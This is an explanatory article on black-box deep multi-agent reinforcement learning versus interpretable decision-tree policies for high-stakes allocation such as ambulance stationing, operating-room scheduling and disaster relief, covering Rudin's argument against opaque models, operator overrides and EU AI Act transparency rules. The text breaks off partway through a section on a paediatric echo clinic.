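# Black-box deep multi-agent reinforcement learning and interpretable methods in high-stakes allocation decisions

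## What are the two kinds of method, and what do they decide?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. It is called deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, or deep MARL, when neural networks make the agents' decisions. One proposed use is deciding who or what receives a limited resource, such as an ambulance, an operating room, a health worker's phone call or a donor organ. Most of these allocation decisions recur day after day under a fixed budget. Deep MARL can find good ways to allocate such resources, but a person cannot tell why a large network made a particular choice by looking inside it. The alternative is a method simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short series of yes-or-no tests, which may or may not allocate resources as well.

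### Stationing ambulances

A dispatcher with three ambulances and four stations must decide where each ambulance waits for the next call. Any ambulance can go to any station, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to place the fleet, few enough to list on a sheet of paper. With twenty ambulances and the same four stations, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

Real cities have even more possible allocations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Nashville, Tennessee, which has 26 ambulances and 36 waiting places, and estimates around 10³³ possible allocations. It does not address which ambulance should answer a call, since services typically send the nearest free one. Other work, such as *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*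 (2025), learns both which ambulance to send and where it should wait afterwards.

In the ambulance example, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: where each ambulance is, which ones carry patients, which calls are waiting, and how often calls come from each district. An *observation* is the part of the state available to one agent, such as its own ambulance's position and nearby calls. An *action* sends one ambulance to one station, and the three actions together make a *joint action*. The *budget constraint* is the number of ambulances, plus any limit on space at the stations. If each station has room for only one ambulance, as Sivagnanam and colleagues assume for Nashville, the number of possible placements falls from 64 to 24.

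A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action. Here it can be minus the response time in minutes, so a six-minute response earns −6. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. Its *return* is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Three calls answered in 6, 4 and 9 minutes, with a discount factor of 0.9, give a return of −6 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.81 × (−9) = −16.89. A better policy brings the return closer to zero.

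The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov game:

G = (S, A₁, …, Aₙ, T, R₁, …, Rₙ, γ)

S is the set of states and Aᵢ the set of actions open to agent i. All n agents act at once. T gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the joint action. Rᵢ is agent i's reward and γ the discount factor. In the ambulance case every agent has the same reward, because the service has one goal. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post by a research group in the field, traces the model to Lloyd Shapley's "stochastic games" of 1953. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* made it familiar to machine learning researchers in 1994.

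The same post corrects a more serious mistake. Papers often say that each agent maximises its own return, but that alone does not define a problem. Whether the north station is a good place for ambulance A depends on where ambulances B and C go, so nobody can judge A's policy without knowing theirs.

### Why a team is hard to train

The obvious approach is one central policy that receives every observation and picks the whole joint action. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, show what this costs in a toy game where robots collect items on a grid and each robot has six possible actions. With three robots the central policy chooses among 216 joint actions, and with five among 7,776. A separate agent for each robot faces only six. In a two-robot version, separate learners solved the task sooner than a central learner, although both ended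 up with the best possible joint policy. (The explosion is not universal. It happens when each new agent brings new things to decide, as each new ambulance does. Dividing the 1,000 controls of a power plant among more agents adds no joint actions at all.)

Agents that learn separately face a different problem. Suppose agent A learns that waiting in the north earns a high return because no other ambulance covers that area. Agent B, learning at the same time, starts waiting there too. A's return then drops, although its policy hasn't changed. This is called *non-stationarity*, because the environment keeps changing from A's point of view. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. One favours paper, the other shifts to scissors, the first adapts in turn, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.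 The convergence guarantees of single-agent learning assume a fixed environment, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that they fail here.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent's actions produced it. If ambulance C reaches a patient in three minutes, all three agents receive −3, including A, which may have been parked across town and contributed nothing. Albrecht and colleagues use the term "multi-agent credit assignment" for the task of working out each agent's contribution.

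The usual remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the agents may use any information, including each other's observations and policies. Afterwards, each acts only on what it can observe itself. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) notes that nobody has formally defined the idea, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats it as a design principle, though the dominant one for cooperative teams. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that training normally takes place in a simulator because the central information is available only there.

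In one common version, each agent has two networks during training. The *actor* is the policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which takes agent i's observation and gives a probability for each action. The *critic* estimates the remaining return, V(s), and its input can be the full state, including ambulances that agent i cannot observe. After each step, the training program compares the critic's estimate with what happened. Suppose the critic estimated the remaining return at −12, the next response took 4 minutes, and the critic's new estimate is −6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the outcome is worth −4 + 0.9 × (−6) = −9.4. That is 2.6 better than the estimate, so the program adjusts the actor to make the same action more likely in similar circumstances. After training, the engineers drop the critic and run only the actors.

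Practical methods are designed to find a good policy, with no guarantee that it is the best one. Amato notes that when each agent observes only part of the state, finding an optimal joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential effort in the worst case.

An ambulance service has a control room, so its agents could share everything while running too. Sivagnanam and colleagues divided the work anyway because of its size. One network distributes the ambulances among regions of the city, and another network for each region assigns vehicles to waiting places, so the agents are regions rather than ambulances. They tested the system in simulation, on call sequences sampled from Nashville's historical pattern. A decision took 0.22 seconds, against 3 minutes for the previous best method, which simulates many possible futures before each decision. Average response time was about 4.8 minutes, 5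 seconds shorter than with the previous method. In this case, dividing the city also improved response times, which were 66 seconds longer on average in a variant that treated the whole city as one region.

### A network and a tree for the same choice

A *black-box policy* is one whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow. The Nashville network that divides ambulances among regions is an example. It has two inner layers, of 256 and 64 units, which give it roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers. That is tiny by current standards, and anyone with the file can print them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its numbers, adds up the results, replaces a negative total with zero and passes the total on. A person could in principle check every step, but no single number stands for anything like "the north has no cover", and the effect of each depends on thousands of others. Topin,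 Milani and colleagues (2021) write in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that network policies are hard to inspect directly because they have thousands to millions of parameters, which interact in non-linear ways.

For contrast, here is an invented policy for one ambulance that has just become free. It is a *decision tree* of depth 2, meaning it reaches an action after two tests.

```
Is another free ambulance within 8 minutes of North?
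  No  -> Is the forecast for North above 1 call per hour?
           Yes -> wait at North
           No  -> wait at Central
  Yes -> Is another free ambulance within 8 minutes of East?
           Yes -> wait at South
           No  -> wait at East
```

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which each internal node compares some function of the observation with a threshold and each leaf holds an action. If the nearest other free vehicle is 11 minutes from North and the forecast is 0.4 calls per hour, both answers are no and the ambulance waits at Central. A dispatcher can work this out in a few seconds, and one who disagrees can point to the line that is wrong. For example, the 8-minute threshold may be too generous in a district with bad roads.

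A single decision tree must grow with the number of joint placements it can order. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree that can order any of the 64 joint placements needs a depth of at least 6. For twenty ambulances, it needs a depth of at least 40 and about 1.1 trillion leaves. Giving each ambulance its own small tree avoids this growth, but then someone reading one tree cannot tell whether the other two will send their ambulances to the same station. Researchers often obtain such trees by *distillation*, in which a simple student policy learns to imitate a trained network.

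### What "interpretable" means

Writers use the word "interpretability" loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed interpretability for their models without defining it, and he distinguished three notions of transparency that are still in use.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

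Lipton wrote about predictive models, and Topin and colleagues extended the notions to decision-tree policies, provided the tree is small enough and its inputs are meaningful. The ambulance tree above is simulatable, but it is decomposable only if a dispatcher can make sense of "forecast calls per hour". If another neural network produces that figure, part of the opacity is now in the forecast instead of the policy. In the Nashville networks, by contrast, the inputs are travel times and call rates, which are quite readable, but what the networks do with them is not. A tree that imitates a network may be easy to read even though the training that produced the network lacks algorithmic transparency.

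A tree is therefore not always interpretable. Lipton observed that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The definition also leaves open whether simulatability means being able to work out one action or to understand the entire policy. A person may be able to work out one action from a big tree without understanding the whole tree, since each decision uses only a single path from root to leaf. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrote policies as plain step-by-step code. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, but acknowledged that no agreed definition of policy interpretability exists. Other researchers cap the depth of their trees, as in *Interpretable ML Under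 the Microscope* (2026). In what follows, an *interpretable policy* is one whose own computation a person can follow, a definition that mainly emphasizes simulatability.

### Interpretable is not the same as explained

Another way to give the dispatcher reasons is to keep the network and add an explanation of it. Lipton calls this *post hoc* interpretability. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights the most influential inputs, a simple model that fits the network's behaviour near one case, or a set of similar past cases. This approach is attractive because it leaves the network unchanged and so does not reduce its performance.

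An explanation of a black-box network may not match what the network computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, explained those actions in words. Such explanations can sound right whatever the first model is computing. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the policy actually computes or does. It is hardly an issue for an interpretable policy, because the reasons are the computation. This is partly why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for interpretable models over explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

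A decision tree distilled from a neural network can be either an interpretable policy or a post hoc explanation, depending on how it is used. If it replaces the network for dispatching ambulances, it is an interpretable policy. If the network is still used for dispatch and the tree only shows control-room staff roughly what the network does, it is a post hoc explanation, and it will sometimes be wrong about the network's decisions.

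People do not meet the stricter standard either. Lipton notes that they have none of the three kinds of transparency. When an experienced dispatcher explains a hunch, the explanation is also post hoc and may have little to do with how the hunch arose.

### High stakes, and who has the last word

An allocation decision is *high-stakes* when a bad choice can kill someone or harm their health, and nobody can undo it. Scarcity makes this worse, because sending an ambulance to one area leaves fewer for the others. Sivagnanam and colleagues warn that a delay in moving vehicles could be catastrophic while an area has no ambulance available, so they consider a 3-minute computation a serious defect.

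Omissions from the reward also matter more when the stakes are high. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective doesn't match the real consequences of a decision. The reward in the Nashville study is based only on response time, so a policy could shorten the city's average while one neighbourhood waits longer, and the return would still improve. Someone who can read the policy might notice this. Someone who breaks the results down by neighbourhood might too, but only for situations that have already come up in testing.

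Some systems carry out their own decisions, while others pass a recommendation to an *operator*, the person who must carry it out, change it or refuse it. Lipton compares a system that gives only a recommendation to an adviser who tells a student which conference to submit a paper to without explaining why. The advice may well be correct, but the student cannot combine it with what she knows herself. A dispatcher who has just heard about a closed bridge has the same problem when a screen shows only "move unit 12 to East".

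Simulations mostly leave this out. In the Nashville experiments, every relocation order took effect, so the 5-second gain came from the policy alone. In a control room where dispatchers can refuse orders, their overrides could erase that gain or increase it, depending on the timing. When a system acts by itself, nobody reads the policy at the moment of decision, so a readable policy mainly helps the people who approve the system beforehand or investigate after something goes wrong.

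## Why is an opaque coordination policy called a liability?

The best-known case against black boxes comes from work on prediction, where one model answers one question at a time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had in mind models that estimate, for example, whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. The argument has three premises:

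1. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it.
2. Black boxes hide errors that people would notice in a readable model.
3. A readable model that performs equally well often exists.

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. Rudin also suggests two rules for governments to consider. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The other, weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

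### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. So any explanation of a real black box is wrong somewhere. Suppose explanations agree with the network 90% of the time, and a control room receives 200 relocation orders a day. About 20 of the explanations will be wrong, and the dispatcher can't tell which ones.

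An explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. Similarly, if North usually lacks ambulance cover at a certain time of day, a tree that imitates the network might give "North has no cover" as the reason for a move when the network was responding to the time.

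This premise is almost a logical truth when the explanation is supposed to cover the whole model, but it is a weaker objection to narrower explanations. Suppose the software reports that the network would have chosen Central if the forecast for North had been slightly lower. An engineer can run the network on the changed input and confirm that this is exactly right. Rudin objects that these "counterfactual" explanations don't help an operator who has information the system lacks, since the smallest change that flips the decision may differ from case to case.

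*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations are approximate but argues that they can still improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Approximate explanations can mislead operators, but this does not show that operators are better off without them.

### Do opaque models hide errors?

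Rudin argues this point from cases. Researchers who trained a network to read chest X-rays noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in some images, which describes the X-ray machine and not the patient's lungs. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

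Both errors were soon discovered. The researchers caught the X-ray fault in an opaque network, and anyone could see the ash. But in the air-quality case, the public could not find out why the model had failed. That is still a serious drawback, because people who don't know what caused one error cannot easily predict where the next will occur.

COMPAS is evidence against secrecy and long forms, but it is little evidence about a neural network that gets its inputs directly from the ambulances' satellite trackers. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and that it would count as interpretable if published.

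These cases are evidence that opacity can delay the diagnosis of a fault, but they do not measure how many more errors people catch when they can read the model.

### Does an equally good readable model exist?

The argument depends most on this premise, because without it Rudin would be asking people to give up performance. The reasoning uses the idea of a *Rashomon set*, which is the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one:

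R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f_best) + ε }

With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. A finite dataset is usually not enough to determine which of many different models is right. Rudin conjectures that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too.

There is some evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy. Three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and then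 correcting the data. Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, writing that an accurate interpretable model can "pretty much always" be found.

Finding it can take a lot of computing. The program that produced the three rules minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point. The program found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, but problems of this kind are hard in general.

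This evidence concerns predictions, mostly from tidy tables of meaningful facts. A bad prediction about one prisoner doesn't change the next prisoner's file, but when a policy coordinates ambulances, one bad placement changes every decision that follows. The Rashomon argument also relies on a shortage of data. Engineers who train a team in a simulator can generate as many emergency calls as they have time for, which largely removes this source of near-ties. Other sources may remain, because many placements must be almost equally good when Nashville has 36 waiting places. Researchers therefore need to measure, for each task, whether a readable team policy can perform as well as an opaque one.

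Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. This is hard to dispute when the interpretable model performs as well, although it takes extra effort to build. When it performs worse, the argument also needs a premise about how much performance is worth giving up for readability, which Rudin does not supply. In 2018, Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but that experience came from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, not from teams of learning agents.

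### What a team adds

Because the value of A's move depends on where B and C go, reading one agent's policy doesn't reveal the team's plan, and it can be unclear whether the team has one at all. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, develops a test for this. Each agent's network must first estimate some facts that people can understand, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then use those estimates to choose its action. The experimenter replaces an estimate with a false value and measures how much the team's performance drops. If a false estimate about B lowers performance, A was relying on B. In simulated games, this test distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. It also identified "lazy" agents, which leave the work to their teammates. A service that looked only at its average response time could miss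 both a lack of coordination and lazy agents.

Grupen also studied AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. The networks had faults that the search hid, so a system can perform well as a whole even when one part is defective. This evidence comes from games and doesn't show how often ambulance software has such faults.

Retraining can also change how a policy coordinates. Neural networks start from random numbers, so two training runs can end with different policies that earn similar returns. Rudin notes that in prediction, too, a small change to the data or the algorithm may yield a completely different model that is just as accurate. In a team, the difference may be a convention. For example, A may cover North while B fills the gaps in one version, and they may swap roles in the next. Dispatchers who had spent a year getting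 used to the old convention would then have to learn the new one. This is an inference from how training works, and the size of the effect in a real control room is unknown.

### Overriding one ambulance

Overrides show most clearly why a team is harder to supervise than a single model. An invented city has four stations and three ambulances. Half of all calls come from North, 30% from East and 20% from South. An ambulance takes 4 minutes to reach a call in the district where it is waiting. Ambulance A is at Central, B at East and C at South. The system orders A to North and leaves B and C in place.

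The dispatcher has just heard that the bridge to North is closed. If A follows the order, it must take a long detour, and calls from North will take 12 minutes on average for the next half hour. The citywide average will be 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 minutes. She could keep A at Central instead, where it can reach East or South in 10 minutes and North in 16. Ignoring the time that B and C spend on the road, the result depends on what they do next:

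| Response of B and C when A stays at Central | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Both stay where they are | 10.0 minutes |
| B moves to North | 5.8 minutes |
| C moves to North | 5.2 minutes |
| Both move to North | 7.0 minutes |

The override improves the outcome in three cases and worsens it in the fourth. The dispatcher is right about the bridge but cannot tell whether to act on it, because that depends on how two other networks will react. If engineers trained those networks in a simulator where every order takes effect, the training included no cases where an ambulance stayed behind after being ordered to move.

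Now suppose B and C each follow the two-test tree from the previous section, and the forecast for North is 1.5 calls per hour. No other free ambulance is within 8 minutes of North and the forecast is above 1, so both trees send their ambulances to North. The dispatcher can predict this from the trees, so she tells B to stay at East, lets C go, and gets the best result in the table. She could correct the mistake because she could predict it, even though the trees were not especially good at coordinating. This advantage shrinks as the fleet grows, since with twenty ambulances she would have nineteen trees to check.

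Engineers could also have the software run the networks with A fixed at Central and show her the next orders for B and C before she confirmed the override. This preview would solve much of the problem in this example without making the networks readable, although she would have to try each alternative separately.

Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that clinicians accept, change, delay or ignore recommendations, so the care patients receive results from a joint human–AI policy. A test in which every recommendation takes effect does not evaluate that policy. The ambulance example shows only that overrides *can* go wrong in this way. Experiments are needed to measure how well operators choose when to override.

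### Contestability, responsibility and changed conditions

Besides catching errors, people give other reasons for wanting a readable policy, and these need different kinds of support.

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision by showing that a fact is wrong or that the rule is unfair. Rudin observes that COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. They could see it at once in a published model. Someone who loses a place on a waiting list has a similar interest in knowing which factors counted. This objection to opacity is mainly one of principle. If a public body owes people reasons when it turns them down, it owes them those reasons even when the decision was correct. The objection applies less clearly to ambulances, because an order to move a vehicle affects a whole district without refusing any particular patient.

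One practical argument is that people stop cooperating with institutions they don't trust. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates an aid organisation that distributes equipment using reinforcement learning, and citizens who refuse its services as their trust falls. Trust here depends on how good and how fair the service is, a rule the researchers chose. The simulation shows why lost trust would matter but gives no evidence that opacity causes it.

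Rudin's concern about responsibility is that companies selling complicated models have little reason to be careful. A prisoner may spend years in jail because of a mistake in a score, while the company that sold it loses nothing. This economic argument is plausible and is supported by an analogy with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It applies to secret models as much as to complex ones. It also seems unfair to blame a dispatcher for following an order that she had no means of judging. With a team of agents, even the engineers may struggle to identify which one was at fault when a district was left without cover.

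Whether a policy still works when conditions change has to be tested. Rudin warns that a medical model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital installs new X-ray equipment. According to Zhao, policies are harder to transfer than predictions, because a policy changes the situations in which it must later act. It may start well at a new hospital and then create situations that its training didn't cover. Readable policies can fail in the same way, but a person who knows what has changed can look for the line it affects, such as the 8-minute test in the ambulance tree.

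### The reply from medicine

The main reply is that people can be justified in using something they don't understand if careful tests have shown that it works. This is routine in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. If patients can reasonably accept these drugs, the reply goes, they can also accept an opaque system that has passed equally good tests.

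Defenders of this view add that convincing reasons have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. People may likewise trust a readable policy because it makes sense to them. If that policy is less accurate than the opaque one, choosing it harms patients' health. On this view, regulators should approve a system for specific tasks, compare it with normal care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep checking it afterwards.

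Critics and defenders of opaque systems both cite a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the same prediction to decide who needed an intensive-care bed could have killed them. Critics conclude that doctors must be able to see such patterns, while defenders conclude that hospitals should use a system only for the decision on which they have tested it. The defenders' remedy is sound, but someone has to realise that the two decisions are different, and a readable model makes that easier.

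The reply is strong when conditions are stable, outcomes are easy to measure and someone has run a trial. A lithium tablet, for example, is the same in every hospital. Ambulance stationing meets some of these requirements, since calls are frequent and response times are known within minutes. An ambulance service could alternate weekly between two policies and compare the results.

This reply is much weaker for most reinforcement learning in healthcare, because the trials are missing. Zhao finds many policies in the literature but little evidence from using them in practice. Most studies of treatment estimate a policy's value from old hospital records. Studies of scheduling and allocation often use detailed simulators, which may leave out how an organisation responds. The Nashville ambulance study is one of these, so its 5-second improvement is not the kind of evidence that justifies a drug.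 The reply is also weak for disasters, which are too rare to test on, and for donor organs, where some outcomes take years to appear.

Whether opacity is a liability also depends on how far the system acts alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

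Someone could accept both Rudin's proposed ban and the reply from medicine, because the ban would apply only where a readable model performs equally well, and the reply is strongest where the readable model performs worse. They would then need to know how large the performance gap is and whether the tests covered the conditions in which the system will run.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these concerns into legal duties. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. According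 to the law firm Reed Smith, an amendment in July 2026 left the substance of the list unchanged.

The list doesn't name operating rooms or donor organs, although some systems for them might fall under point 5(a) or under the separate rules for medical devices. It is also unclear whether a system that only positions idle ambulances, like the one in Nashville, is "dispatching" them.

Three articles matter most here:

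- **Article 13** requires the provider, who develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as an ambulance service, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
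- **Article 86** gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out, this right applies even when a human took part in the decision.

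Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply as of December 2026. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

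Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

None of these articles prescribes a type of model. The Act contains nothing like Rudin's proposed ban, so a provider may sell a neural network for dispatching ambulances even if a short decision tree would perform as well. Article 14 refers to interpretation tools, which can include post hoc explanations. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but sets no standard for how faithful they must be to the system's computation. Rudin had already made this complaint about the EU's earlier data protection law.

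The Act also does not specifically address teams of agents. Article 14 would entitle the dispatcher to keep ambulance A at Central. It does not explicitly require that she be able to foresee what B and C will do in response, though a regulator might decide that this is part of understanding the system's limits.

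## How much performance is at stake?

The *performance gap* is the return of the black-box policy minus the return of the interpretable policy on the same task. If the gap is positive, choosing the interpretable policy lowers the return by that amount; otherwise, there is no loss.

Few allocation studies directly measure the performance gap between deep methods and readable ones. Most compare a deep method with hand-written rules, such as "start the longest operation first". These comparisons show what a service might gain by replacing its rules with a network, but they tend to overstate the performance lost by using a readable policy, because a trained readable policy might beat the hand-written rules too. The comparisons below, for operating rooms, relief supplies and a heart clinic, all took place in simulators.

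### Operating rooms

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital with six operating rooms and a ten-hour day. Each day starts with 55 planned operations. About eight urgent patients then arrive at random times, and on roughly 39% of days an accident brings in five emergency patients at once. Each room is an agent, and all six use the same network. When a room is free, the network either starts the next patient from one of eight types of surgery or leaves the room empty. It decides for one room at a time, and its input includes the earlier choices, so it never assigns the same patient to two rooms.

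The network learned to maximise a daily score:

score = sum of (v − c × w²) over all patients operated on − 0.005 × overtime

Here v is the value of the operation, from 8 points for a minor one to 50 for a complex one. The wait w and the overtime are measured in six-minute slots, and c ranges from 0.002 for planned patients to 0.005 for emergencies. An emergency patient who waits five hours, or 50 slots, for an operation worth 50 points adds 50 − 0.005 × 50² = 37.5 points.

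The researchers ran the network and six simple rules on the same 500 simulated days. These are the daily averages for the network and three of the rules:

| Policy | Score | Urgent and emergency patients left untreated | Average delay | Total overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 772.6 | 0.41 | 107 min | 4.6 hours |
| Planned patients first, longest operation first | 758.6 | 4.07 | 136 min | 7.7 hours |
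| Urgent patients first, longest operation first | 738.2 | 0.22 | 129 min | 4.0 hours |
| Follow the morning plan | 669.3 | 0.15 | 85 min | 3.2 hours |

The network beat the best rule by 14 points, or 1.8%. Scores vary a lot from day to day, but over 500 days the standard error of the difference is at most about 5 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

Few hospitals would accept that best rule, since it leaves four urgent or emergency patients a day untreated. On days with an accident it outscores the network by 838 to 814, while leaving 7.5 such patients untreated against the network's 1.0. It can score higher because there is no penalty for never treating someone. The hospital only loses that patient's points, and planned operations can make up for them. The network leads the rule that puts urgent patients first by 4.7%.

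The weights also barely penalize overtime. An extra hour in one room subtracts 0.05 points, while a minor operation adds 8, so finishing on time did little to raise the network's score. A hospital with different weights might see a different ranking. The paper's abstract describes better results on seven measures, but over all 500 days the network came first only on the combined score, and at least one rule beat it on each of the other six. The network is still a good compromise. When Liu and colleagues rescale the seven measures to run from 0 to 1 and average them, it comes first with 0.81, against 0.70 for the next best.

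They also compared the network on one day with an optimiser that was given every patient's arrival time and the length of every operation in advance. The optimiser scored 872 and the network 756. No real scheduler has this information, so the 116-point difference reflects the network's lack of it as well as any faults in its policy.

### Relief supplies after a disaster

In Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, the agents are six relief centres that hold perishable supplies. Each day for 20 days, a centre divides its stock between local people, a reserve and shipments to the other five centres, which take one to four days to arrive. It knows its own stock and demand, but all it knows about the others is the share of demand each one met the day before, plus what is on its way to and from them. The centres have a common reward:

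reward = 2 × (service at the worst-served centre) − 3 × (service gap) − 4 × (shortfall of total service below 60%)

Service is the share of demand met, and the service gap is the centres' average distance from their mean service. Total service above 60% does not increase the reward. If the centres meet 75% of all demand one day, but the worst-served centre meets only 30% and the gap is 0.20, the reward is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. If they meet 65% another day, but the worst-served centre meets 40% and the gap is 0.15, the reward is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35.

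The networks trained on 160 simulated disasters, and the researchers tested them on 20 new ones:

| Policy | Total demand met | Demand met at worst-served centre | Service gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 66.9% | 23.7% | 0.264 |
| Share any surplus equally | 69.8% | 34.2% | 0.213 |
| Share any surplus according to need | 69.9% | 32.1% | 0.220 |
| Networks with separate critics | 56.0% | 27.7% | 0.180 |
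| Networks with a central critic | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.177 |

The central critic clearly helped, but the best networks met less of the total demand than the centres would have met without sharing. The worst-served centre did 1.4 percentage points better than under equal sharing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trade-off was better in a simulation of Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022. Without retraining, the same networks met 45% of demand in the worst-served county, against 42% with equal sharing, and this time the difference was significant. Total service was 69%, against 75% with equal sharing. Charlotte County, the hardest hit, went from 35% of demand met without sharing to 55%, while Lee County fell from 92% to 77%. The simulation only approximates the real disaster, because Chowdhury and colleagues inferred demand from power cuts and aid registrations and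 took supply figures from a food bank.

Whether the networks performed better depends on how much total service a relief agency would give up to protect the worst-served community. The networks also had an advantage in the comparison because they could send supplies that local people still needed, while both sharing rules let a centre ship only what remained after it had met local demand. The networks shipped about twice as much. The study did not test a rule such as "keep 80% for local people and send the rest to the worst-served centre", which would be as readable as the two sharing rules and could also send supplies that local people still needed.

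### A heart clinic where the rules were enough

Deep learning does not always beat hand-written rules. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (Sun, Tierney and colleagues, 2025) models a children's heart ultrasound clinic at Stanford with seven rooms, six ultrasound specialists and 38 appointments a day. Its deep learning system has a single agent, a network that decides every minute which waiting patients get a room and a specialist.

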